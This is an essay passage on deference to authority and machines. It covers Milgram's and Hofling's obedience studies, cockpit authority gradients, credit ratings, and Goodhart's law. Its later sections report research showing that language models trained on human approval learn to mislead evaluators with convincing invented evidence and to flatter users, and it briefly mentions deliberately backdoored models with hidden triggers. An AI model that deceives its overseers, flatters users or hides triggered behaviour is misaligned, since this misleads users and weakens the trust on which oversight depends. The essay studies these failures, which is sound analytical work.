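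Psychologists usually use "obedience" to mean something narrower than doing as one is told. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* lists its typical elements as a legitimate authority, a demand that the person sees as immoral, a feeling of conflict, and compliance despite it. By this definition, the clerk doesn't obey the program when she presses "pay", because she thinks the payment is correct. She would be obeying the director if he told her to pay a bill she thought was fraudulent and she paid it anyway.

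Obedience to people and reliance on machines can both lead someone to carry on despite a sign that something is wrong. Research on obedience is useful here because experimenters changed who gave the orders, who else was in the room and how close the victim was, and counted how many people refused.

### Milgram's experiments

Milgram (1963) told volunteers at Yale they were in a study of learning. As the "teacher", each volunteer had to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock after every wrong answer, using a machine with 30 levels from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the version researchers usually treat as the baseline, the learner shouted protests from the next room and eventually stopped responding. If the teacher hesitated, an experimenter told him to go on. Of 40 participants, 25 (62.5 per cent) continued to 450 volts. The more familiar figure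 of 65 per cent comes from a version in which the learner only pounded on the wall, according to Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram’s Experimental Conditions*.

Milgram ran 23 versions of his experiment. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined the 21 in which obeying meant giving the maximum shock in *Meta-Milgram*. Across these, 323 of 740 participants (43.6 per cent) obeyed, so most people refused at some point. The table gives the baseline and some of the versions that differed most from it.

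| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Baseline: learner protests from the next room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Someone else gives the shocks while the participant reads the questions | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Experimenter leaves and can only be telephoned | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
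| Two experimenters give opposite instructions | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

When the two experimenters disagreed, or the fellow teachers walked out, the learner's protests were no more alarming than in the baseline, but someone else in the room now treated them as a reason to stop. The fellow teachers were actors, and their refusal may have worked both by suggesting that the learner was really in trouble and by showing that nothing happened to people who quit, two effects that Milgram's design can't separate.

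Participants obeyed more when they were further removed from the harm. Obedience fell by half when they had to touch the learner, and it was almost universal when somebody else pressed the switch.

These groups were small, so four out of 20, for example, is compatible with a true rate from about 6 to 44 per cent. But when Haslam and colleagues analysed all 21 versions together, disagreement between experimenters, refusal by peers and closeness to the learner each still predicted less obedience, while the prestige of the setting did not predict obedience. The experimenter's scientific status does not seem to have been essential either, since 11 of 20 participants went to the maximum when another apparent volunteer took over and chose the shock levels.

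### Did the participants obey, or did they trust the experimenter?

In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher (2012) argue that Milgram's participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed that the research was worthwhile. This explanation, known as engaged followership, challenges the famous interpretation of Milgram's results as proof that ordinary people will follow orders blindly.

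Part of their evidence comes from the experimenter's standard phrases. Participants tended to continue when he said that the experiment required it, but they typically refused when he gave a direct order, telling them that they had no other choice. This pattern is hard to explain with a theory of blind obedience. However, the direct order came last in the sequence, so only people who had already resisted several times heard it, and they might have refused whatever he said next.

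Haslam and Reicher also report that obedience was higher in the versions where participants identified more with the experimenter. But nobody measured identification at the time. Haslam and colleagues explain that social psychologists and students later rated how strongly a participant in each version would probably have identified with each side. These raters may simply have had a good sense of which versions would produce obedience.

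*A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports a newer experiment, with real but tolerable shocks, that offers some support. Researchers asked participants who said they had not chosen to disobey why they hadn't. In 31 of 70 cases, the reasons included helping the science, for example by not spoiling the data.

Milgram's archives at Yale complicate both accounts. According to the British Psychological Society, Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to interviews that 91 participants gave immediately after the experiment and found little sign of engaged followership. Most of the participants doubted that anyone had been seriously hurt. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) draws on an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully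 believed that they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than people who did not.

Other researchers who reanalysed Milgram's archive read it differently. In Scientific American, they argue that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed in the shocks, and that their distress would be hard to explain otherwise. But participants may have been unsure, and someone who has just given 450 volts has a reason to say afterwards that he never believed in them.

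The sound recordings also show that the sessions were less orderly than the published accounts suggest. In *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, Petrova (2026) describes an analysis of 136 sessions by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy. Each shock was meant to be one step in a five-step memory test. None of the fully obedient participants followed the steps throughout, and they broke the procedure in 48.4 per cent of their sequences. People who later quit broke it in 30.6 per cent of theirs. The most common violation was reading the next question aloud while the learner was screaming, so he could not have heard it. Participants devoted to the science would presumably have tried harder to get usable answers, though panic could explain the lapses too. The experimenter rarely corrected them.

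The experimenter also often went beyond the four standard phrases in his script. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) summarises historical work arguing that Milgram adjusted his procedure until it produced high compliance and edited his film of the experiments to play down resistance.

For these reasons, 62.5 per cent is a poor estimate of how many people would knowingly hurt a stranger on command. The differences between versions of the experiment are more reliable because Milgram staged them all in much the same way, though participants may have found some versions less believable than others.

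The doubts make the experiments more relevant to machines in one respect. If a participant assumed that Yale would not let anyone die during the experiment, he was relying on the university to have made the procedure safe. The clerk likewise assumes that somebody must have tested the program before the company bought it. Both people hear a warning and suppose that someone better informed has already dealt with it.

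### Nurses and the telephoned overdose

In 1966, Charles Hofling and colleagues tested obedience among hospital nurses. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty and told each of them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. He said he was in a desperate hurry and promised to sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. The label on the box gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. The nurses had never met Dr Smith, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules did not allow orders by telephone. Still, 21 of the 22 set out to give the drug, which was actually a harmless placebo, before a hidden observer stopped them.

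The researchers also described the situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, and 31 said they would refuse. The pilots with the false engine fire showed the same gap between what people say they would do and what they do. They wrote that they would want more evidence than they had actually used. But Hofling's two groups worked in different hospitals and most of the second group were students, so the size of the gap among nurses is uncertain.

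About half of the nurses who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high, even though the limit was printed on the box in their hands. They missed this warning as Skitka's students missed events that their aid did not announce. The other nurses saw the warning but overrode it, assuming that a doctor's dose must be safe.

Rank and Jacobson tried a different version in 1977 and got nearly the opposite result. They telephoned 18 nurses, using the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew, and ordered an overdose of Valium, a familiar drug. The nurses were free to consult colleagues. Only two of the 18 prepared to give it.

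Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once, so we can't be certain which of them mattered. The doctor's name seems the least likely explanation, because a nurse should have more reason to trust a doctor she knows than a stranger on the telephone. Familiarity with Valium probably helped, because a nurse who knows what too much of it does can see the danger for herself. A nurse who had never heard of Astroten could see that 20 milligrams exceeded the label's limit of 10, but she didn't know what that dose would do to a patient and could imagine that the doctor had a reason for ordering it.

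Colleagues would also help because a nurse who is uneasy about an order can ask one of them whether it looks right, which is easier than accusing a doctor of a mistake. JoVE's *Obedience* attributes the lower compliance to the chance to discuss the decision, but that is a stronger claim than the study's design supports.

People are more likely, then, to act on a warning if they can understand it without the authority's explanation and have someone else to take it to. The clerk can understand a warning that a bank account number differs from the one on file. The message "anomaly score 0.83" is more like the label on a box of Astroten. She knows the number is high, but not what could go wrong if she ignores it.

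Clinicians today probably fall somewhere between always obeying a wrong order and always refusing it. In a 2020 simulation by Delaloye and colleagues (also described by Simply Psychology), an actor playing a senior doctor gave 48 pediatric resuscitation teams an incorrect drug order, and 24 of them followed it. Having colleagues present is therefore not enough if nobody speaks up. Teams were more likely to follow the order when their members raised weaker challenges and when the actor was more domineering.

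### Captains and first officers

Pilots call the difference in standing between a captain and a first officer the authority gradient, an idea Elwyn Edwards introduced in the 1970s. If the gradient is too steep, the first officer keeps quiet or only hints at a problem. If it is too flat, the two may argue when one of them needs to decide.

In an airline simulator study published in 1971, Harper, Kidera and Cullen had captains feign subtle incapacitation during the final approach. In about a quarter of these flights, the aircraft hit the ground because the first officer did not take control in time. Some first officers probably hesitated to take over from a captain, while others may not have realised that anything was wrong with him. The crash rate alone doesn't distinguish deference from a failure to notice, a problem shared by Hofling's study of nurses.

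A 1994 review by the US National Transportation Safety Board covered 37 major airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the crew's actions had played a part. In 31 of them, the board found that crew members had not adequately monitored or challenged each other's errors. Often a first officer had failed to challenge a captain's decision, such as continuing an approach that the captain should have abandoned. The captain was flying in about four-fifths of the accidents, although captains and first officers normally split the flying about equally.

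The excess of accidents with the captain flying fits the idea that crew members find it harder to correct a captain than a captain does to correct them, though captains may also take the controls more often in bad weather. The board studied only flights that crashed. Without a count of unchallenged errors on flights that landed safely, the 31 accidents can't show how much failing to challenge an error raises the risk of a crash.

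The authority gradient and trust in a machine combined in the Air Florida crash of January 1982. Ice had blocked sensors on the engines, so the gauges showed more thrust than the engines were producing. During the take-off run in Washington, the first officer said several times that something did not look right. He had only his impression of how the aircraft was accelerating, which was correct. The captain answered that the reading was fine, and the first officer partly withdrew his objection. The aircraft hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, killing 78 people.

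Milgram's participants became less obedient as they got closer to the person they were hurting. First officers are in danger themselves if a flight goes wrong, but evidently that doesn't always make it easier for them to speak up. Airlines now train crews to challenge one another.

### Do people obey robots?

In *Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), researchers at the University of Manitoba describe testing robots as bosses, with a tedious task in place of Milgram's electric shocks. Participants renamed computer files by hand, in ever larger batches, and could leave whenever they liked. If they tried to leave, the experimenter urged them to continue, using phrases based on Milgram's. The experimenter was either a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat or a Nao, a robot 58 centimetres tall with a child's voice. The researchers expected people to obey the man and essentially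 ignore the robot.

*Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* reports that 86 per cent of participants continued a very tedious task to the end when a man told them to, and 46 per cent when a robot did. The groups had only about a dozen people each, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The paper concludes only that a robot can, at the very least, pressure people into continuing such a task.

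Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please continue, we need more data*, extended the work to robots with different bodies and to one that participants knew was remotely controlled. About half of the participants continued for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. Neither the robot's body nor its apparent autonomy had a detectable effect, but the groups were small, so the study could have missed one. The researchers suggest that the robot's perceived authority may matter more.

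Later experiments by psychologists at SWPS University in Poland found smaller differences. In Grzyb, Maj and Dolinski's 2023 version of Milgram's procedure, participants had ten switches to press, each apparently giving another person a stronger shock than the last. Ninety per cent pressed all ten, whether a professor or a humanoid robot gave the instructions. Maj and colleagues reported a file-renaming task in 2025 in which 75 per cent of participants obeyed a human and 63 per cent obeyed a robot. Those working for the robot also renamed fewer files.

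People therefore seem to obey machines about as much as they obey other people, or somewhat less. None of these experiments found that people obeyed a robot more. But each time a university had put the robot in charge, so participants may have been obeying the researchers behind it. They would presumably be less likely to obey a robot without that backing.

A machine needs some authority to make people do what they would rather not do, but it can mislead people who want its help just by seeming competent. Only half of the participants who were asked to rename files for a robot kept going. They were bored and wanted to leave, and the robot had to talk them out of it. In the smoke-filled building, all 26 participants followed a robot to the back exit. If they believed the fire was real, they wanted a way out, and the robot seemed to offer one.

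### What carries over to a machine that only advises

The table sets the clerk's program beside the three human authorities.

| | Milgram's experimenter | Doctor on the telephone | Captain | Payments program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why people defer | Standing of science and the university | Rank, and fear of annoying a doctor | Rank, experience and fear for one's career | Record, and the employer's decision to use it |
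| Can they ask for reasons? | Yes, but he gives stock replies | Yes, but doctors may resent it | Yes, if there is time | Only if the program supplies them |
| Is a second authority at hand? | Only in some versions | Not for Hofling's nurses; colleagues for Rank and Jacobson's | Instruments and air traffic control | Ledger, supplier and colleagues |
| Who gets the blame? | The experimenter accepts it | The doctor promises to sign, but the nurse broke the rules | Mainly the captain | Usually the clerk |
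| Can they see the harm? | They hear it in most versions | Only later | Yes, and they share it | Rarely |

The main difference between the program and the authorities in obedience studies is that the program has a track record. Milgram's participants had never met the experimenter, and Hofling's nurses had never spoken to Dr Smith. We can therefore learn almost nothing from research on obedience about how deference grows over hundreds of correct answers, or when that deference is justified. The clerk who sets aside a hunch has good evidence that the program is usually right, while a participant who set aside his doubts in Milgram's laboratory had little evidence that the experimenter was a good judge of what the learner could stand.

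Disagreement from a second source probably weakens trust in a machine, as it weakens obedience to a person, provided that people notice it. In the virtual evacuation that Wagner describes, a crowd running the other way made people less willing to follow the robot. Skitka's students usually followed the aid's false prompts even though their gauges contradicted the prompts, but a gauge doesn't interrupt people the way a second experimenter does. The second source also has to be independent. Having a partner at the same screen did not significantly help Skitka's students, perhaps because both people were watching the same aid.

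An authority's own reasons are a weaker safeguard. When Milgram's participants asked whether the learner could be injured, the experimenter told them that the shocks caused no permanent tissue damage, a claim they had no way to test. An explanation from the clerk's program has the same defect unless it points her to something she can look up elsewhere, such as an order number.

The clerk is even further from the victim than Milgram's participants were. Her position is most like that of the participants who read out the questions while someone else gave the shocks, because she only passes on the program's judgement. But those participants could hear the learner, whereas a clerk who wrongly holds a small supplier's payment may never find out that he couldn't pay his staff. Distance also kept many of the people who relied on the British Post Office's faulty accounting system from knowing about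 the harm it caused.

Fear of authority should not carry over from people to programs, since a program can't punish anyone, and contradicting it isn't embarrassing. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) mention a suggestion by Miller and colleagues that people obeyed in Milgram's experiments partly because others disapprove of sudden, open defiance. A clerk who defies a program in private doesn't face that disapproval.

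Her employer can make her afraid to disobey again, however. Suppose the company asks for a written explanation only when she overrules the program. If she wrongly holds a payment, she has to defend herself to the director, but if she wrongly approves one, she can point to the program's mark. She then has a reason to follow the program even when she thinks it is probably wrong, which is closer to obedience than to trust. Regulators gave credit ratings a similar force when they wrote the ratings into their rules.

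Responsibility has a more complicated effect. Milgram thought obedient people handed responsibility for their actions to the authority. Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm* objects that he had no independent evidence of this, and that it can't explain why others in the same situation refused. A little evidence from nurses links responsibility to refusal. According to JoVE, Krackow and Blass found that nurses who refused a doctor's order felt more personally responsible than those who complied. But careful people may simply feel more responsible, which could also explain why the pilots who felt accountable made fewer errors.

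Fear of blame can also lead people to protect themselves instead of preventing errors. In *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses*, nurses who feared legal trouble often double-checked orders in pairs, but on busy wards they sometimes skipped this and went by routine. They also kept careful records to protect themselves and tended to conceal mistakes. A clerk who expects to take the blame might likewise save screenshots of the program's mark instead of ringing the supplier.

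Hospitals and airlines can help subordinates by making it safer to object. That would help the clerk if she had spotted a duplicate and was afraid to hold it, but not when she hasn't opened the invoice. Nor would it have helped the nurses who never noticed the dose on the box.

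## What happens when someone aims at the signs people trust by?

The clerk's company chose its payments program from several. The buyers could not inspect how any of them worked, but one program explained each mark in clear notes, and the buyers took the notes as a sign of quality.

Suppose half of the programs on the market are good, and 90 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the poor ones write clear notes. A program with clear notes then has an 82 per cent chance of being good. The makers of poor programs see that clear notes sell, and they improve their programs' notes until 90 per cent of those programs write clearly too. A program with clear notes now has a 50 per cent chance of being good, the same as one picked at random.

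This differs from ordinary overtrust, in which people give too much weight to a sign whose meaning stays the same. The buyers' 82 per cent was correct when they worked it out. It became wrong because their reliance on the sign gave makers a reason to produce it without the quality behind it. A buyer whose trust exactly matched last year's programs would still choose badly this year.

The makers don't have to intend to deceive anyone. In *Hostile Epistemology*, Nguyen compares such cases to junk food. A company that tries out recipes and keeps whatever sells may end up exploiting people's weakness for salt and sugar, though it was only pursuing profit.

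### Four ways a trust signal can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law, called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure happens because no sign measures quality perfectly. Suppose the company tests 50 programs on old invoices and buys the one with the highest score. That program is probably good, but it was probably also lucky in the test. If luck and real differences in quality contribute equally to the spread of scores, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the best estimate of a program's quality is halfway between its score and the average, so a program that scores four points above average is probably only about two points better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional failure the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' theorem shows how much to discount the score.

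How much to discount a sign depends on how often it is badly wrong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the goal plus a random discrepancy. When the discrepancy is normally distributed, very large discrepancies are extremely rare, and the paper finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. If the discrepancy instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge discrepancies are more common than equally huge values of the goal, and among the top scores, a higher score tends to go with a worse outcome.

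Extremal failure happens when someone searching for the strongest sign ends up outside the range where the sign worked. Among ordinary programs, those that report more confidence in their marks may well be right more often. But if a developer generates thousands of versions and keeps the one with the highest average confidence, that version may report 100 per cent confidence in everything, including its reading of a blank page. *Embedded Agency* describes this failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because behaviour changes sharply at the extreme.

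Causal failure occurs when a sign accompanies quality without producing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which informative answers are both longer and better, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, if the clerk's company required at least 200 words in every note, it would get padded notes.

Adversarial failure happens when someone deliberately games a sign that people trust by. When Nguyen buys alcohol, he assumes that a better-designed label means a worse drink, because many new companies spend their effort on marketing. If enough buyers adopted his rule, those companies could switch to plain labels, and he suspects that some already have.

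The company's buyers could correct for a lucky test score by testing the winner again on fresh invoices. That wouldn't help much against a maker who knew which invoices were coming, because someone who games a sign can adapt to the correction.

### Clarity as a signal to stop

Clear notes are persuasive partly because of how it feels to read them. In *The seductions of clarity*, Nguyen argues that people can't investigate everything that affects them, so they need a quick way to judge when they have thought enough about something. They use the feeling of clarity as a sign that they can stop, and keep thinking while they are still confused.

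He uses "clarity" to mean the feeling of understanding, which a person can have without understanding anything. To be certain she understood an invoice, the clerk would have to investigate it fully. The feeling is a useful shortcut because it lets her stop sooner, but that also means it can be mistaken. Anyone who can produce the feeling artificially can therefore make her stop before she finds the flaw.

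Psychologists have studied one part of this feeling, fluency, which is the ease with which people process information. Nguyen cites findings that people more readily believe statements that are familiar or printed in a legible font. Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach calculated that fluency is a good guide to truth when a person encounters more true statements than false ones, and that it works better as the proportion of true statements rises. When a machine is very accurate, nearly every fluent note the clerk reads is true, so she has good reason to accept fluent notes and little practice at doubting them.

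Nguyen doubts that fluency alone would make people abandon an important inquiry. A better counterfeit imitates the whole experience of understanding, in which scattered facts fit together and people can then easily sort new cases and explain them to others. A conspiracy theory can provide all of this. Once someone accepts that a hidden group controls events, they can easily explain almost anything, including outsiders' objections.

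Someone giving a false explanation has two advantages over someone giving an honest one. He can make it as satisfying as possible because it doesn't have to be true, and it has to hold up only until people stop looking. He can improve his chances by making something else confusing. For example, a fraudster might send a clerk a tangled query about one invoice and a simple forged bill on the same afternoon.

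People can change their shortcuts when they discover that these have misled them. Bridge builders soon find out if a theory is wrong, because their bridges fall down. People may never discover their mistakes about morality or a complicated social question, and Nguyen expects manipulators to prefer such subjects. The clerk's work is between these cases, since only some of the program's errors are discovered.

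Nguyen calls his account a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. The findings on fluency support part of it, since they show that people become more willing to believe a statement, but they don't show that a feeling of clarity makes people stop inquiring. To test that, an experimenter would have to vary how clear an explanation felt, hold its accuracy fixed, and record how soon people stopped checking. Nguyen also denies that people who fall for false clarity must be lazy or gullible, since anyone with limited time has to use some shortcut.

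### Credit ratings before 2008

Nguyen's other example of seductive clarity is the single score or ranking that stands in for a complicated judgement. A credit rating is one such score, grading the risk that a borrower will fail to pay, and AAA is the safest grade. Moody's and Standard & Poor's had graded company and government bonds for decades, and AAA bonds very rarely defaulted.

Investors who couldn't study every bond could reasonably choose bonds by their grade, and many stopped doing their own analysis. Regulators added to this reliance. From 1975, for example, US rules let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds. Many pension funds could buy only bonds above a certain grade, whatever their own analysts thought.

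Issuers therefore had a strong reason to build securities that would earn the grade, and they paid the agencies for the ratings. A bank would pool thousands of mortgages and divide the right to the repayments into slices. The bottom slice took the first losses, and the top slice lost money only after the lower ones had lost everything, so a pool of risky mortgages could yield a large AAA slice. Banks then pooled the lower slices from many deals and divided those again. The results, called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), often had large AAA slices of their own.

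The safety of a top slice depends on whether the loans fail separately or together. Take ten loans, each with a 10 per cent chance of default, and a top slice that loses money only if at least five default. If the loans fail independently, the top slice loses money about 0.16 per cent of the time. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that house prices fall everywhere. Each loan has a 55 per cent chance of default if they fall and a 5 per cent chance otherwise. The average default rate is still 10 per cent, but the top slice now loses money about 7.4 per cent of the time, roughly 45 times as often.

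The agencies made their rating models available to issuers, so a bank could try different pools until it found the cheapest one that passed. This tends to select the pools whose risk the model most understates, even if nobody at the bank knows where the model is wrong.

The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that Moody's gave AAA ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities from 2000 to 2007. Only six private-sector US companies held that rating in early 2010. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. A downgrade is not a default, but many collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) also defaulted. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver writes that Standard & Poor's had put the chance of a AAA-rated CDO defaulting within five years at 0.12 per cent, but about 28 per cent defaulted, more than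 200 times as many.

Ordinary mortgage securities did much better than that. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig (2018) tracked mortgage securities that private firms had issued up to 2008, and found that those rated AAA had lost 2.3 per cent on average by the end of 2013. The AAA rating was least reliable for CDOs, which banks had built from the riskier slices of other deals. CDOs were also the least like the bonds on which the rating agencies had earned their reputation.

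The models would have handled the nationwide fall in US house prices badly even if nobody had aimed at the grade, so the default figures alone can't separate gaming from poor forecasting. John Griffin and Dragon Tang provided better evidence of pressure on the grade in a 2012 paper that analysed 916 CDOs. They found that a leading agency often allowed a larger AAA slice than its own main model supported, and that the CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. An agency that refused such adjustments risked losing the issuer's business to a competitor.

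After the crisis, governments tried to reduce the reliance on credit ratings that had made them worth gaming. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required US federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules. In October 2010, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, published principles against relying on ratings mechanically. A European Union regulation of 2013 requires financial firms to assess credit risk themselves. But analysing every bond is expensive, and ratings have stayed in use. In 2020, the US Federal Reserve used them to decide which companies' bonds its emergency programmes could buy.

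### Training on people's approval

Developers have a similar problem when they use people's approval to train a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a set of the model's answers, and the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

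The developer wants correct answers, but training rewards answers that people are predicted to approve. If people tend to approve confident answers with statistics in them, the reward model learns to score such answers highly, and the language model learns to write them. An error lowers the score only if people would have caught it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with small models of the time. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and people with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The researchers paid evaluators more for correct decisions and didn't tell them whether an output came from the model before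 or after RLHF.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, one using general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models, and the other using people's judgements of similar arguments. The table gives their main results. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
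|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved, so nearly all of the extra approval came from something other than better answers. Evaluators put slightly more effort into checking the programs after the model was trained, spending 558 seconds on average instead of 540 and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could still pass every test an evaluator wrote. On the questions, both versions of the model invented evidence, but evaluators found the trained version's inventions more convincing.

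In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later raised serious doubts about these numbers. They examined the code and found that it had cut the passages short, and that in roughly 87 per cent of cases what remained did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given any of the passage. The language model therefore usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise one, so training could teach the language model little except how to sound right.

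Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used general preferences, with the full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and the misleading pattern disappeared. But they reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. The pattern also disappeared when they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, so missing information may not fully explain it. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute how strongly it operates in ordinary RLHF.

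The critique weakens the 2024 figures as an estimate of what normal training does. It also suggests that the danger is greatest when judges have little to go on, as when people rate a legal or medical answer they can't check, because training then rewards persuasion more. If a model can find the right answer and its judges can recognise it, being right is a good way to win approval.

### Flattery, length and speed

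In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering, and withdrew it within days. The company explained afterwards that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its usual tests and trials with users had looked good. It later called that the wrong decision.

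Users' votes reward flattery because people like being told they are right. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who got flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more.

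OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave flattering replies to fewer than 6 per cent of prompts designed to elicit them, down from 14.5 per cent for the earlier model. The company chose the prompts and measured the results itself. A model could improve on such a test by avoiding open praise while still agreeing with the user too readily.

Longer explanations also make people more confident in a model's answers, even when the answers are no more accurate. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* by showing people models' answers to multiple-choice questions with explanations of different lengths. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal estimate of its own certainty, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

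AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which one language model judges the answers of others, also used to favour long answers. Yann Dubois and colleagues corrected its scores for length in 2024, and its rankings then agreed more closely with people's votes on Chatbot Arena, with the correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction removes one way of gaming the benchmark, though people's votes may still favour length.

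Speed is a less obvious cue to confidence. A person who answers at once usually feels sure, so others reasonably take a quick answer as a confident one. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, had 113 participants watch a person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. The same rules generated both sets of choices. Participants thought both agents were more confident when they answered faster, and speed made a somewhat bigger difference for the robot.

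They also rated the robot's confidence higher overall, at 54 out of 100, compared with 46 for the person. The gap was similar when the researchers called the machine a "computer algorithm" and showed no picture of it. The gap shrank to 4 points for questions about which of two countries had more people, and there was no significant overall difference when the task was judging emotions from faces.

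A further experiment gives a reason for the gap. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79 per cent of the time and the other 54 per cent. When the researchers then made both equally accurate, participants still rated the previously better one as more confident (59 against 55). A good record can therefore make an agent's later answers look more confident, even when they are no better than a rival's.

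Colombatto and Fleming also let 52 people revise their choices after hearing advice. When the advice disagreed with them, the odds of switching were about four times as high if it came from an algorithm as from a person, though both advisers were equally accurate. The researchers did not vary the speed of the advice in this experiment, so it can't show that people follow a fast machine more than a slow one.

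According to Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better*, people who waited 9 or 20 seconds for a chatbot's answer rated the AI more favourably than people who waited 2 seconds, though the content was the same. NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* suggests that users may take the pause as a sign that the AI is thinking. The delay did not change how much people used the AI or how they wrote their requests.

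The difference in tasks may explain why the results conflict. Picking out a striped pattern takes only a moment, so hesitation looks like doubt, whereas a person normally needs some time to give a considered answer to an open question. A machine's delay depends on the hardware, the length of the answer and the developer's settings, as well as on how much computing went into the problem. A developer could add faster servers or a deliberate pause, whichever impressed users more, without changing the answer.

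### A record built to be spent

Someone may be right for a while in order to be believed later, so even a good track record can mislead. It still seems harder to fake than clear notes or a well-timed pause, because a source can only build one by being right. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models how people come to trust an adviser whose motives they don't know, and when that adviser gains by exploiting their trust.

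Suppose, for example, that an outside agent vouches for new suppliers to a clerk, first on an order worth $1,000 and then on one worth $20,000. An honest agent always tells the truth. A hostile agent works with fraudsters and collects the value of any order on which he deceives the clerk, but gains nothing by telling the truth. If he lies, the clerk finds out after she has paid and never listens to him again.

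If the hostile agent lies in the first round, he gets $1,000 and loses his chance at the second. If he tells the truth first, he gets nothing in that round but can lie in the second and collect $20,000. He therefore tells the truth first whenever the second stake, s₂, is larger than the first, s₁.

Honest and hostile agents then behave identically in the first round. If the clerk initially thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the agent was hostile, she should still think so after his first recommendation turns out well. Her expected loss on the second order is 5 per cent of $20,000, or $1,000, the same as if the first order had never happened. If a hundred small orders came before the large one, a hostile agent who knew the large one was coming would be truthful about all of them.

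The successes show that the agent can tell a sound supplier from a fraudulent one, but not what his motive is. Laplace's rule and the rule of three, used earlier to estimate reliability from a run of correct marks, assume that the next case is like the previous ones. That assumption is reasonable for accidental errors, but it fails when the source chooses when to err, and a fraudster would choose a large payment.

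In Sobel's full model, a hostile adviser may lie early, so an adviser can gradually earn credibility by being honest. If half of all hostile agents lied about the first order, a truthful recommendation would reduce the clerk's suspicion from 5 to about 2.6 per cent. In the full model, a hostile adviser's interests also oppose those of the person he advises, so helping her harms him. In the two-round case, if telling the truth hurt him as much as lying would benefit him, he would wait until the second round to lie only if the second stake was more than twice the first.

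The clerk's program has no aims of its own, but an insider who can alter it could let it mark payments correctly for years and then have it approve one large transfer to his own account. Researchers have deliberately built language models with hidden triggers of this kind. Wen and colleagues tested a detection method on one that writes flawed programs when a certain cue appears. The method worked well on that model but did little better than chance on the models that had become misleading through training on approval.

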